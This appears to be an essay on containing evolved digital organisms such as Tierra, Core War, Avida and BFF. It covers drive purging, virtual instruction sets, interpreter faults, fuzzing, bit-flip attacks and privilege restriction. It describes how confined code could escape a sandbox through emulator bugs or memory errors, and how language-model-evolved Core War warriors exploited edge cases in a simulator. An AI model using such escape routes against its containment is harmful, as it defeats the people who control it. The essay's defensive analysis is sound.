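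A deleted file in the ordinary part of the drive is more dangerous than data that only purging would remove, because a curious new owner can restore the file with free software and run it. Clearing the drive removes that file, so for native code it provides most of the benefit, and purging deals with a much smaller remaining risk. Purging is still worth doing because it takes little more effort on a modern drive.

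Altered firmware is the exception, since the computer executes it at every start without anyone's help.

A virtual genome is the least worrying remnant, because no physical processor can run it. Someone would have to recover it and load it into a copy of Tierra. It would be easier to start with Ray's own ancestor, since he had released a version of Tierra for personal computers. Purging a Tierra machine is good practice but adds very little to the experiment's safety.

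### Keeping the results

A purge also destroys the experiment's data. Ray told Levy, "I'm making a record of every birth and death." The record let him work out why one variant had beaten another. He also needed working genomes for his fresh soups. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to check, before erasing anything, whether the law requires them to keep records, and a research funder may also require this.

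Exporting records from the isolated machine risks letting organisms out, which the purge is meant to prevent. The risk grows with the number of transfers, so a single export at the end of a project is safer than one a week. Storing genomes as text also reduces the risk, because no processor will run a text file by accident, although anyone can convert it back on purpose. Tierra has 32 instructions, so a researcher can write each one as a letter or a digit. At 80 instructions each, 29,000 genomes fit in a 2.3-megabyte text file, which is small enough to email. Native code can also be stored as text, with two characters for each byte.

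The computer that receives the file should accept only the expected characters. Checking the file's name or type would not be enough, because an early version of Stuxnet traveled inside engineers' project files. The laboratory should write the export to a new drive or a write-once disc and never bring that drive back into the isolated room.

Encrypting the archive adds protection with little extra work. No processor can run a genome while it is encrypted, and destroying every copy of the key later disables every copy of the archive, including forgotten ones. But if the key is lost by accident, researchers can no longer study the archived organisms.

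A researcher using a simulator may not need to export genomes. If the simulator draws its mutations from a pseudo-random number generator, the researcher can repeat a run exactly from the ancestor, the settings and the generator's starting number. Native code on a real computer is much harder to repeat, because timing and other programs affect the run. Repeating runs instead of exporting genomes therefore works best for virtual organisms, whose genomes are also the least dangerous to export.

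### An order of work

A laboratory that wants to reconnect its computers could proceed as follows:

1. **List everything that stores data.** The list should include backups, USB sticks, printers and network equipment, and somebody should compare it with the purchase records.
2. **Export the results and test the export.** A researcher should open the file on a separate isolated computer and compare checksums while the originals still exist.
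3. **Shut down every machine on the isolated network.** Nobody should start an old operating system again after this point.
4. **Deal with the firmware.** A technician starts each computer from a clean external drive and reinstalls the manufacturer's firmware, or compares the installed version with the manufacturer's copy. This comes before the purge because malicious firmware could put files back on a clean disk. If serious doubt remains, the laboratory should replace the motherboard. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* recommends watching for unexpected writes to the firmware, which could reveal tampering during the experiment.
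5. **Purge the drives.** The technician uses each drive's own sanitize command, and destroys any drive that lacks one or reports an error. Burning or melting a drive works, but bending it or shooting a hole through it can leave readable pieces.
6. **Verify the purge.** See below.
7. **Record what happened.** Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest a certificate for each device with its serial number, the method, the tool and the name of whoever checked the result.
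8. **Install fresh software and reconnect.** The software should come from the original suppliers and not from the laboratory's backups.

Chandramouli and Hibbard consider checking the drive's completion status and looking for errors enough to verify a purge, unless the organization requires more. Organizations have good reason to require more, because Wei and colleagues found a drive that reported success with all its data intact. The technician can fill the drive with copies of a distinctive phrase before the purge, then search the whole drive for it afterwards. This takes a few hours at most on a typical drive and would have exposed the failure that Wei and colleagues found.

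The search cannot reach the spare blocks. Inspecting them requires taking the drive apart, as Wei and colleagues did, and even that can't confirm that an encrypted drive has deleted its key. A laboratory can use self-encrypting drives from the first day, then both delete the key and erase the blocks at the end. A genome would then survive in usable form only if both methods failed.

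## Running creatures on a virtual instruction set

Air gaps and purges are meant to keep copies of a creature from reaching another computer. If the creature is written in a virtual instruction set, copies that reach another computer can't run there without an interpreter, because no processor can execute them directly. This protection doesn't require staff to follow a procedure correctly for years, but it does depend on the quality of the interpreter and on who else has installed it.

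### Why Ray simulated a computer

In October 1989, Ray took his plan for native-code creatures to the artificial-life group at Los Alamos. Levy writes that Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested he instead invent a computer, simulate it on a real one, and write his creatures in a language that worked only in the simulation. They based the suggestion on Alan Turing's insight that any digital computer can emulate any other.

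Ray (1993) remembered the visit a little differently in *How I created life in a virtual universe*. He recalls that only Steen Rasmussen, who was already doing similar experiments, fully believed in the plan. Langton, Farmer and two colleagues doubted it because ordinary machine languages are so brittle. The essay does not mention any advice about security. Dibbell (1995), in *Viruses Are Good for You*, writes that Ray dropped the original plan because the risk of an accidental release seemed too great. These accounts are compatible, since simulating a computer reduces the risk of release and also makes it possible to design a machine language that tolerates errors.

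In 1991, Ray gave safety, the brittleness of native code and portability as his three reasons for the simulation. Creatures written in a real processor's code would become obsolete along with the processor, while a simulator can move to new machines.

Ray (1996), in *The Virtual Machine*, adds that somebody would have to modify an ordinary computer considerably before anything could evolve on it. An ordinary computer doesn't flip bits in its programs, it crashes when it runs randomly altered code, and it doesn't kill old programs to make room for new ones. Ray therefore thought that native creatures might spread to other computers of the same kind, but probably wouldn't evolve there, or even reproduce, unless those computers had the same modifications. He was too optimistic about reproduction, since viruses reproduce on unmodified computers all the time, and Ray himself had written a self-replicating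 program for a real computer before he built Tierra.

### How the interpreter runs a creature

Tierra gives each creature a virtual processor, which is a small record in the computer's memory. The record contains four registers that hold one number each, a stack of up to ten numbers, an error flag and an instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. The interpreter runs a few instructions for each creature in turn.

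Ray (1995), in *The Virtual Computer*, describes the cycle that the interpreter repeats for every instruction:

1. Fetch: it reads the number in the memory cell that the pointer indicates.
2. Decode: it works out which instruction the number stands for.
3. Execute: it runs its own routine for that instruction.
4. Advance: it moves the pointer to the next cell, unless the instruction was a jump, which sets the pointer directly.

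We can follow a short genome through this cycle on a simplified machine. The machine has 60,000 memory cells, numbered 0 to 59,999, and 32 instructions. Five bits can form exactly 32 patterns, so every pattern is a valid instruction. The genome uses four of them, with numbers chosen for the example:

| Number | Five bits | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11010 | Copy the contents of cell B into cell A |
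| 8 | 01000 | Add one to A |
| 9 | 01001 | Add one to B |
| 20 | 10100 | Jump to cell C |

A, B and C are registers that hold addresses. The genome 26, 8, 9, 20 occupies cells 59,994 to 59,997. B and C start at 59,994, the creature's first cell, and A starts at 59,998, the first cell after the creature.

The interpreter fetches the 26 from cell 59,994 and decodes it as the copy instruction. It copies the contents of the cell at address B, which is the same 26, into cell 59,998. Then it advances the pointer to the 8, which raises A to 59,999. The 9 raises B to 59,995, and the 20 sends the pointer back to the start.

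The second round copies the 8 into cell 59,999 and adds one to A, raising it to 60,000. No cell has that number, so the interpreter wraps the address by dividing it by 60,000 and keeping the remainder, 0. The next two rounds copy the 9 into cell 0 and the 20 into cell 1. After 13 instructions, the last two cells of memory and the first two hold a complete copy of the creature.

This genome has no instruction to stop. If the machine let it run for about 240,000 instructions, it would fill the entire memory with 15,000 copies. But however it mutated, the creature could never write outside the memory's 60,000 cells, because the interpreter turns every address into one of them. Tierra is stricter, since a creature there can write only to its own block of memory and to one block for a daughter.

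#### Why the genome is only data to a real processor

In this example, the physical processor executes the interpreter, not the creature, whose numbers only determine which of the interpreter's routines runs next.

A physical processor made to run the same four bytes would interpret them according to its own instruction set. On an ordinary PC, 26 followed by 8 is a kind of subtraction. The 9 and the 20 begin a logical operation that also uses the next byte, and neither operation would copy the genome.

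#### Why evolution can't add new abilities

A creature can only do what some instruction allows, so if no instruction sends a message over a network, no mutation can produce a creature that does. If each of the 32 instructions affects only the registers, the soup and Tierra's own records, then any sequence of them has the same limits. A reviewer can therefore check 32 routines and the simulated operating system around them, without inspecting the roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible genomes of 80 instructions. Ray describes the Tierran world as fully self-contained, with no connection to the physical world.

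Ray notes that instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation, so a creature could in principle work out the bytes of a virus that runs on a PC. The barrier would still hold, because those bytes would remain in the soup, where the PC's processor never executes them.

The creatures do affect the real computer in one way, because natural selection influences what it writes to disk. Tierra's gene bank manager can save a new genotype to disk once it has replicated twice and produced an identical offspring. However, the manager assigns the file's name, and the contents are still Tierran code.

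The protection weakens if a researcher connects the creatures to more equipment. Ray (1995), in *Living Together*, warns that confined organisms are not necessarily harmless and recommends restricting the devices they can use. For example, an instruction that operates a robot arm would let creatures move things in the laboratory without escaping the simulator. The networked version of Tierra later let creatures move between computers, so its interpreter had more to control.

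### Core War and Avida

Programs had been competing inside a simulated computer for several years before Tierra. A. K. Dewdney introduced the game Core War in *Scientific American* in 1984. Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a language made for the game's simulator. The simulator places the warriors in a ring of typically 8,000 cells and executes them in turn (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, *Digital Red Queen*, 2026). A process dies when it tries to execute the instruction DAT. Some warriors scatter DATs around the ring to kill their opponents, and others survive by copying themselves.

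Ray wrote that Core War programs could replicate but, "fortunately", not evolve. He designed Tierra's language to be much smaller than Redcode, the language of Core War. The versions of Redcode he examined have about ten operations, but most take one or two numbers, which makes about 10<sup>11</sup> different instructions. Tierra has 32 instructions, none of which takes a number. To jump, a creature names a short pattern, and the interpreter searches nearby memory for the matching one. If it finds no match, it sets the error flag and skips the jump.

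Handling errors this way helps evolution because a damaged creature can keep running. It also protects the host system, since a meaningless instruction does not crash the computer.

Avida gives each organism its own private memory and a place on a two-dimensional grid. As Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues explain in *Computational Life* (2024), an organism replicates by requesting new memory, writing its program there and splitting. It gets more running time if it performs useful computations. Private memory should prevent the kind of parasitism Ray saw, because an organism cannot run code in a neighbor's memory.

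The three systems differ in how well they protect programs from each other. A Core War program can overwrite anything in the ring, a Tierran creature can read and run its neighbors' code but not change it, and an Avida organism has private memory. These differences don't affect the risk of escape, because all three systems run their programs inside a simulator. Removing Tierra's write protection, for example, could make its creatures evolve very differently without making the host computer any less safe.

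Spafford proposed studying viruses in an environment unlike any existing computer, and he cited Core War as a precedent. An interpreter can provide such an environment, but it can also simulate an existing computer, in which case the creatures that evolve in it consist of real machine code.

### Replicators that arise from random programs

Tierra and Avida both start with a human-written ancestor, whereas Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random bytes. They used BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A typical soup contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, the software paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and separated them again. A program could overwrite itself and its partner, and the software did not reward copying.

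Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. The team detected takeovers with a measure based on how well the soup compressed, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes.

The replicators were rarely there at the start. The team saw only three takeovers in another 1,000 runs, which lasted just 128 rounds each. Mutation was not necessary either, since replicators took over in roughly half of the runs when the team turned it off and paired the programs in a fixed pattern. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators arose because programs kept rewriting themselves and each other.

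This makes it harder to decide which experiments need containment. A soup of random code can produce self-copying programs, so a laboratory may have them without knowing it, even if nobody wrote one. Whether they appear depends heavily on the language. They never arose from random programs in two versions of SUBLEQ, a single-instruction language, although handwritten replicators often took over in both. The shortest replicators the team could write were 60 bytes in one version and 25 in the other, which may be too long to arise by chance.

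Brainfuck normally has commands for input and output. The team replaced them with commands for copying bytes, so BFF programs could interact only with each other. This contains the programs well, whether or not that was the reason for the change.

#### Emulated processors that exist in hardware

The team also ran random programs on emulators of the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080, two real processors from the 1970s. In the Z80 experiment, a grid held 16-byte programs. The software joined two neighbors into a 32-byte memory and ran them for 256 steps. It wrapped every address to fit within that memory, so a write to address 40 changed the byte at address 8.

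Several generations of replicators appeared. The early ones copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack, and later ones used the Z80's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. On the 8080, where all the code shared one long memory, the replicators always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated.

These creatures lack the protection that Ray claimed for Tierra. He argued in *Containment* that nobody had ever built Tierra's computer in hardware, but a physical Z80 can execute a genome that evolved on the emulator. The genome might not replicate there, however. The early Z80 replicators relied on the emulator to start the stack at the end of the 32 bytes, so that anything they pushed landed on their neighbor. A real computer would usually have its stack somewhere else.

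The 8080 replicators also depended on the experiment, which kept restarting execution at random places. Four bytes of their code write only two new bytes, so a strip of 400 bytes writes 200 before execution runs off the end. The restarts gave the strips many more chances to copy themselves. A real 8080 would probably run such a strip once, damage some memory and crash.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not discuss containment, and the risk from their experiments seems tiny. Somebody would have to load the bytes into a decades-old computer, which is unlikely to be connected to anything important.

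The same experiment would need more care if it emulated a current PC or phone processor. The emulator would still confine the creatures while they ran, if it also blocked instructions that communicate with external devices. But a saved genome, unlike one written in an invented instruction set, would be native machine code for millions of computers, so the laboratory would need to control its disks and backups as carefully as if it had used no emulator.

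### Core War programs written by a language model

Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve Core War programs, called warriors. Their system prompts GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write warriors and then modify them. It tests each warrior in 20 simulated battles with random starting positions. To preserve variety, it sorts the warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind.

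These warriors are not quite digital organisms. Some copy themselves during a battle, but the outside software decides which ones to keep and modify.

In the first experiment, the system evolved warriors against each of 294 human-written opponents, with 1,000 attempts per opponent. Between them, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the opponents. A typical warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 percent, so most were specialists. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7 percent on average.

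The second experiment ran for many rounds, and each new warrior had to fight all the earlier champions. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors became better at fighting human-written programs they had never faced. One evolved warrior beat 80 percent of human-written opponents. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in performance, though not in code.

These results suggest that brittleness offers less protection than it did in 1991. Kumar and colleagues say that most earlier attempts to evolve warriors worked only in small versions of the game. A model trained on a lot of code can propose sensible changes, so fewer of its attempts produce broken programs. This would presumably be true in native machine code too. A laboratory that uses a model this way should not rely on most mutations producing broken programs.

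Kumar and colleagues make much the same safety claim as Ray, writing that Core War's artificial machine and language make it "impossible for any generated code to execute outside the sandbox". Their appendix shows, however, that they had to add code around an existing Python simulator to handle edge cases that the model's warriors exploited. In one case, exponential growth produced astronomically large numbers.

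Python lets whole numbers grow until the computer runs out of memory. Starting with 2 and squaring forty times in a row gives a number that takes up about 137 gigabytes. A warrior that did this could bring the host computer to a halt without escaping the simulator. A confined program can therefore still affect the real computer in ways nobody intended, though this doesn't contradict the claim.

Redcode does not confine the language model. The text the model produces is harmless here because the software treats it only as a Core War program. If the software ran the same text as Python, the simulated machine would offer no protection.

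### How secure a virtual instruction set is

In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray says that the virtual system "provides absolute security" because the creatures can run only there. This is true if the interpreter works exactly as intended and if no outside computer has an interpreter for the same language.

Absolute security requires an interpreter without errors. The interpreter is an ordinary native program, which can typically open files and use the network even though the creatures can't. If the programmer of the simplified machine forgot to wrap addresses, the four-instruction creature would write to cell 60,000 and beyond, into memory that might belong to the interpreter. A serious enough fault of this kind could let the numbers a creature writes change what the interpreter does.

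#### Where else the interpreter runs

Even with a perfect interpreter, a creature can live on any computer where somebody has installed Tierra. Two of Ray's reasons for the simulation therefore conflict, because the portability that keeps Tierra from becoming obsolete also gives its creatures more places to live. A creature in Macintosh machine code can run only on a Macintosh, while by 1996 a Tierran creature could run on DOS, Windows, Macintosh, Unix, VMS and Amiga computers. Dibbell told readers where to download the source code and how to order a ready-to-run version on disk for $50.

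In practice, this hardly mattered, because few people had Tierra, and those who did had chosen to run creatures. It would matter much more for a language whose interpreter is already on most computers. The Melissa virus of 1999, for example, was a macro in a Microsoft Word document. No processor executes Word's macro language directly, but every computer with a suitable version of Word had the interpreter. Ray had compared his creatures to a word processor's text file to show that they were safe, but Melissa was a self-replicating program inside a word processor's file.

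In 1995, Dibbell described Telescript, a language for programs that travel between computers on their owners' behalf. He thought the programs would be fairly safe because they could not bypass their interpreters. But he also expected interpreters to spread until the whole network resembled a single computer. Something similar has since happened with JavaScript, which nearly every web browser can run.

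A virtual instruction set therefore protects other computers only if they lack the interpreter. A laboratory that wants this protection should invent its own language instead of using a popular one such as JavaScript, or change which number stands for which instruction in Tierra. There are about 10<sup>35</sup> ways to assign the numbers, so a creature from one laboratory would almost certainly fail in another laboratory's copy of Tierra. However, flipping a given bit would then produce a different instruction, so mutation would work differently and the results would be harder to compare with Ray's.

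#### Translation into native code

People can also translate a creature into a language that real computers run. Ray did the reverse to make the ancestor, translating his self-replicating program for a real computer into Tierran. He hoped that evolution would produce useful software. According to Dibbell, he planned to take promising programs out of Tierra, remove their ability to replicate, and translate them into standard programming languages.

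Translation is very unlikely to happen by accident, because a translator would have to replace everything that Tierra's operating system does for a creature. Someone who only wanted a self-copying program for a PC could write one with much less effort. The more realistic danger is that a researcher translates a useful program without noticing that it can still copy itself. Evolved code is hard to read, so the researcher should test the program on an isolated computer before using it anywhere else.

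## How errors in the host program can open a way out

Ray's claim of absolute security depends on the interpreter doing exactly what its programmers intended. He was more cautious in Tierra's manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), where he calls the program "research grade" and warns that it "may not be completely bug free". Most bugs in a simulator only spoil results or stop a run. A bug threatens containment when it lets numbers that a creature controls change something outside the soup.

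### Kinds of interpreter fault

The interpreter keeps the soup in one block of the computer's memory and its own records, such as the virtual processors and the reaper's queue, in other blocks that may be close by. If the routine for one instruction leaves out the address check, a creature can reach those records with an address past the end of the soup. Ray wrote Tierra in C, which does not check such accesses unless the programmer adds the check.

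The damage depends on what the creature overwrites. If the memory is unused, nothing happens. If it holds another creature's registers, that creature behaves strangely, which a researcher could easily mistake for a mutation. If it holds an address that the interpreter uses, the interpreter will later read or write in the wrong place. The worst case is overwriting a value that determines which native code runs next, because the physical processor may then execute code that no programmer chose.

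A creature can also damage the interpreter's records without using a bad address. If the interpreter didn't check whether a virtual processor's ten-number stack was full, an eleventh number would overwrite the next item in the processor's record.

Interpreters often check a value in most places but not everywhere. SecurityWeek describes a case that the security researcher Chris Evans made public in 2016. Linux media players could play music from the Super Nintendo game console by emulating the console's audio processor, so a music file was a program in an instruction set that PCs don't have. The emulator normally trimmed each register to its size on the real chip, and other routines relied on this, but at least two instructions skipped the step. Evans wrote a file that pushed a register out of range and then used further instructions to turn its value into a pointer to the emulator's own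 data. Playing the file gave him control of the media player.

This closely resembles an escape from Tierra, since a program in a virtual instruction set made a PC run arbitrary native code. But Evans designed the file using the emulator's source code and a debugger. In one of his earlier attempts, the emulator wrote outside the simulated memory and kept running, so a run that doesn't crash may still contain stray writes.

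Some faults involve no stray access. In the networked version of Tierra, the observation software divided by zero if creatures lived on a computer where none had been born. A Macintosh version could get stuck in a loop on long runs, once its gene bank file had grown large. Such faults interrupt an experiment without giving a creature any control, but they show that reviewing the routines for the 32 instructions is not enough. The code that counts, displays and saves creatures also handles data that the creatures produce.

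### The crashes of May 1996

Tierra's interpreter changed too often to become reliable through long use. Ray reports that he replaced all the code for the virtual processor in August 1991, added three instruction sets a year later, and rewrote the instruction-decoding code in 1994. He wanted other people to be able to "painlessly swap in their favorite CPU architecture", and each swap brought in untested code.

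Network Tierra, in which creatures could move between computers, added instructions for using the network and for running several processors in one creature. Some of these features had been in development for years but had never run until Ray's group wrote a creature that used them.

On May 15, 1996, the group started that creature, the network ancestor, on four computers with mutation switched off, and it ran for five days. The only problem they noticed was that a creature requesting data on the other computers always received data on the same one. They later traced this to a mistake in the ancestor's own code. The following week they sent the software to Tierra's other developers.

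Another test began on four computers on May 27, this time with mutation. The system quickly crashed with segmentation violations. A segmentation violation occurs when a program tries to use memory in a way the operating system has not allowed, such as writing to an address outside the regions assigned to it. The processor detects the attempt, and the operating system normally stops the program.

The first test had lasted five days but covered very little, because without mutation every creature was a copy of the ancestor and ran the same code. Instructions that the ancestor didn't contain never ran, and the others received only the kinds of values that the ancestor gave them. Mutants ran the remaining instructions, and several of these turned out to be faulty. The group spent about two weeks fixing them and resumed testing with mutation in the week of June 10.

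On June 14 the group wrote a routine that periodically killed every creature on one computer so that immigrants could repopulate it. More faults appeared as soon as they added it. When the first creature entered the empty soup, the simulator made errors in memory allocation and in the queues that decide which creature runs next and which one dies. The repairs took a week because many separate pieces of code were failing.

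The crashes of May 1996 prove that creatures could make Tierra's host program misuse the real computer's memory. The operating system contained the damage, at least when a stray access went outside the program's own memory. It would not have detected a stray access within that memory, so there were at least as many stray accesses as crashes. A segmentation violation alone doesn't show whether the program was reading or writing, and reading the wrong memory is usually less harmful. Nothing suggests that any creature gained control of a computer.

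Tierra includes a large body of code for detecting internal errors, but Ray advises users to compile it only while debugging. This was reasonable for someone who wanted long runs on slow computers and saw errors as a threat to the results. A laboratory that relies on the interpreter for containment has good reason to keep the checks on during long runs, even though they slow the program, because rare mutants are most likely to appear then.

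### Why mutation works like fuzzing

Software testers deliberately do what mutation did to Network Tierra when they fuzz a program, feeding it large amounts of random input to see whether it fails. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace their version of the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working over a phone line. Noise on the line added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that these crashed basic programs.

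The three then wrote a program called fuzz that generates random characters, and fed 88 standard Unix programs up to 100,000 characters at a time. Miller and his colleagues compare the method to "a random walk through the state space, searching for undefined states". On the six versions of Unix that they tested at length, some of which had been through commercial testing, between 24 and 33 percent of the programs crashed or hung.

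Random input exposes these faults because programmers mostly test what they expect users to do. An interpreter takes the genomes it runs as input, and mutation produces genomes that nobody would think of writing. Tierra's original ancestor is 400 bits long, so flipping one bit can produce 400 different programs, and flipping two can produce 79,800.

Mutants probably test an interpreter more thoroughly than random genomes would. A random sequence of instructions will rarely request memory, fill it and divide, so it leaves much of the simulated operating system unused. A slightly damaged replicator may do all of that and then do something odd. Many modern fuzzers likewise alter valid files instead of generating random ones, and keep those that reach new parts of the code. Evolution instead keeps the genomes that replicate, which may or may not favor one that exploits a fault.

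A fast computer also reaches rare faults much sooner. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten billion instructions. Ray's laptop, at 12 million instructions an hour, would have taken about five weeks to reach it. A simulator that executes 100 million instructions a second would take less than two minutes. An interpreter that seemed sound in 1991 could therefore fail within hours on a modern machine, even if its code had not changed.

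Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung. They did not check whether its output was correct, so a program with a stray write that altered an unimportant number would pass. But random input did expose a bug in an ordinary utility that came from the same programming practice that had let Morris's Internet Worm overflow the user-lookup service and break into computers.

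### From a crash to an escape

Almost any bad address can crash the interpreter. A crash also stops the creatures, because only the interpreter runs them. The crash stage is well documented in Network Tierra.

Corrupting the host without crashing it takes more luck. The stray write has to land in memory the interpreter is allowed to use, and the altered value must not cause a crash soon afterwards. The damage could outlast a restart, because Ray designed Tierra to save the soup, its internal records and its global variables to disk and read them back when a run resumes. The faults of May 1996 may well have corrupted memory in this way before they crashed anything, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. Early in 1997, a burst of messages could leave one of the computers permanently unable to receive anything while its copy of Tierra kept running. The cause was an error in how the program handled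 signals from the operating system, not a stray write, but it also left the host running in a state its programmers had not intended.

Controlled execution means that the physical processor runs native instructions that the creature's data supplied or selected. This requires particular values in particular places, whereas a wrong value almost anywhere can cause a crash. Evans achieved controlled execution with his music file. No evolved creature appears to have done so in any published experiment.

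A creature that achieved controlled execution would still not have escaped, because its genome would work only in Tierra. To replicate elsewhere, it would need native code that finds another computer, sends a copy there and gets the copy to run. The Internet Worm did all of this after its overflow, but Morris had written every part beforehand. A creature could in theory send the interpreter along with itself, so it would not have to evolve a native copying routine, but it would still need native code to send and start both. No digital organism is known to have replicated outside an experiment through an interpreter fault.

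### Errors in the hardware

An interpreter with no bugs can still fail if the computer does not run it correctly. Cosmic rays and faulty memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and some flips can disable a correctly written check.

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, showed how a single flipped bit could be used to attack the Java virtual machine, which runs programs written in a virtual instruction set. Before running an untrusted program, the machine checks that the program treats every piece of data as the type it is. Other researchers had proved that Java's type system was sound, so a program that passed this check should have been unable to access anything it wasn't given.

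The attack program obeys all the rules and passes the check. It fills as much memory as it can with copies of one address, then waits for a bit to flip in one of them. The altered address usually points to an object of the wrong type, which lets the program write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory and take control of the virtual machine.

About 70 percent of single-bit errors in the virtual machine's memory would have let the program take over. Govindavajhala and Appel also flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's physical memory. The program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials (33 percent) on IBM's version of the virtual machine, and in 112 of 292 (38 percent) on Sun's. They then caused real errors by holding a 50-watt lamp about two centimeters from the memory chips. The attack worked in roughly 71 percent of some 15 trials on IBM's version. While they were adjusting the heat,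 too many errors at once often damaged the software on the disk so badly that they had to reinstall the operating system.

These figures are far too high for a digital organism, because Govindavajhala and Appel designed their program to make nearly every error useful. They cite an earlier study of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers that was not designed to exploit errors. An error in its code compromised security with a probability of about 0.1 percent.

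The attack program also filled up to 60 percent of the physical memory, whereas a Tierran soup is tiny. If each of its 60,000 instructions takes one byte, a random flip in a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about a 1 in 290,000 chance of hitting the soup, where it would just cause another mutation. Only flips in the interpreter or the software beneath it threaten containment. If the interpreter took up one megabyte, about one flip in 16,000 would hit it, and most of those would do nothing or cause a crash.

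Bit flips are more common than programmers often assume. In March 2026 Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, reported that about 25,000 of the roughly 470,000 crash reports sent by the Firefox browser in one week, or 5 percent, showed signs of a flipped bit. He considers his method conservative and thinks hardware defects may cause up to 10 percent of the crashes. Computers with bad memory crash more often than others, so the share of affected computers is presumably smaller. Svelto says such a computer often has a single bad bit in its memory. A laboratory can check for bad bits by running a memory test before a long experiment.

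Software can also flip bits. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing one row of cells many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighboring rows. This effect, known as RowHammer, remains a problem after more than a decade of countermeasures. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites recent attacks on DDR5, the current standard for PC memory, and on the memory of graphics processors. It also cites a 2021 attack that runs in JavaScript. That attack is the most relevant to digital organisms because a JavaScript program cannot choose physical addresses or write outside its own data, yet it can flip bits by using its own memory in an unusual pattern. Researchers are still working out how much use a chip can take before bits flip, and *HARE* (2026) presents a faster way to measure this.

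A Tierran creature is unlikely to cause such flips by accident. A soup of 60,000 bytes fits in the cache, a small store of fast memory in a modern processor, so most of the creatures' reads and writes never reach the memory chips. A soup of several gigabytes would not fit, but a creature would still have to access the same few rows of memory thousands of times within a fraction of a second to cause a flip.

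Error-correcting memory deals with most random bit flips. It stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Govindavajhala and Appel point out that three wrong bits in the same group may go unnoticed, as may errors that occur between memory and processor if the correction covers only the memory. They recommend recording every corrected error and shutting the computer down, or at least stopping untrusted programs, if several occur in a short time. RowHammer attacks have succeeded against error-correcting memory, but it is still a cheap improvement for a laboratory concerned only with accidents.

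### What each remedy leaves open

The simplest remedy for stray addresses is to wrap them back into the soup, as the simplified machine does. If the soup has 65,536 cells, the interpreter only has to keep the lowest 16 bits of each address, which is called masking. The interpreter should do this whenever it accesses the soup. Evans's emulator instead trimmed values when it stored them in registers, so omitting this step in two places was enough to defeat the protection. Masking soup addresses does not protect the stacks, queues and message buffers, which need their own limits.

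Programmers can avoid most of these omissions by using a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, which normally checks every array access automatically. An access outside the array then stops the program or raises an error instead of changing other data. Svelto notes that even after a bit flip, Rust code will often fail cleanly. But a memory-safe language doesn't prevent mistakes that break none of the language's rules, such as updating the wrong creature's record. Python also checks array accesses, but it didn't prevent the runaway numbers in Kumar and colleagues' Core War simulator. The compiler or runtime can also contain faults, and the Java attack shows that the language's guarantees depend on working hardware.

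A smaller interpreter leaves less room for programming errors. Tierra's manual lists compile-time options for sexual reproduction, several kinds of memory protection and a connection to ALmond, a monitoring program that can run on another computer. A laboratory should leave out whatever an experiment doesn't need, starting with the network connection. It can also move displays and statistics into a separate program, so that a fault there can't damage the interpreter. A small instruction set also makes the interpreter easier to check, but it may limit what can evolve, and researchers usually want more from their organisms as a project goes on.

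Fuzzing would have exposed the faults of May 1996 before the software went out to other developers. A laboratory can run the interpreter for a few days with a high mutation rate and all the error checks on, and repeat this after every change to the code. It should record the random number generator's seed so that it can reproduce any crash.

A test without failures is stronger evidence the longer it runs. If ten billion randomly chosen trials produce no failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about three in ten billion. This holds only if later trials resemble the earlier ones. Evolving organisms may not meet that condition, because after a month the soup may contain genomes unlike any in the test.

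Formal proof covers every possible genome, including those that have not evolved yet. The programmer writes a precise specification, for example that no instruction changes anything outside the soup and Tierra's own records, and proves with a computer's help that the code obeys it. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C. An interpreter for 32 simple instructions could be much shorter. Conrad Watt and colleagues have written an interpreter for WebAssembly, a virtual instruction set that web browsers run, and proved that it follows its specification. Engineers use it to test faster interpreters by giving both the same random input and comparing the results. This catches wrong answers that cause no crash, which Miller's method would have missed.

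A proof may not cover the compiler, the operating system or the code that saves genomes. The specification can also be wrong, for instance if its author forgot that creatures can fill the disk. Govindavajhala and Appel point out that the proofs about Java assume the computer faithfully carries out its instruction set, which is no longer true when a bit flips.

The remaining remedy is to assume that the interpreter will fail and to limit what a failure can do. The laboratory runs the interpreter under an account that cannot use the network and can write to only one folder. A creature that took control of the interpreter would then have only those rights, and would need a second fault, in the operating system, to get further. An ordinary virtual machine can add another layer of protection, although hypervisors have flaws too. Restricting privileges takes an afternoon at most and works against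 undiscovered faults, so it is worth doing even with a proven interpreter.

Restricting the interpreter's privileges doesn't protect the programs that later read its files. Beagle, which displayed Tierra's results, ran only on DOS, so anyone who ran Tierra on a Unix workstation had to transfer the records to another computer. If an analysis program mishandles an unusual genome, the fault occurs on that second computer, which may be an office PC with full access to the network. The laboratory should fuzz its analysis programs too, and run them with the same restrictions as the interpreter.

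## Whether evolution would find and use such an error

Chris Evans used source code and a debugger to take over a media player. Mutation works without either, but it can produce millions of variants, and the crashes of May 1996 show that some variants trigger faults. To escape, a creature would have to trigger a fault in a way that puts a working copy on another computer.

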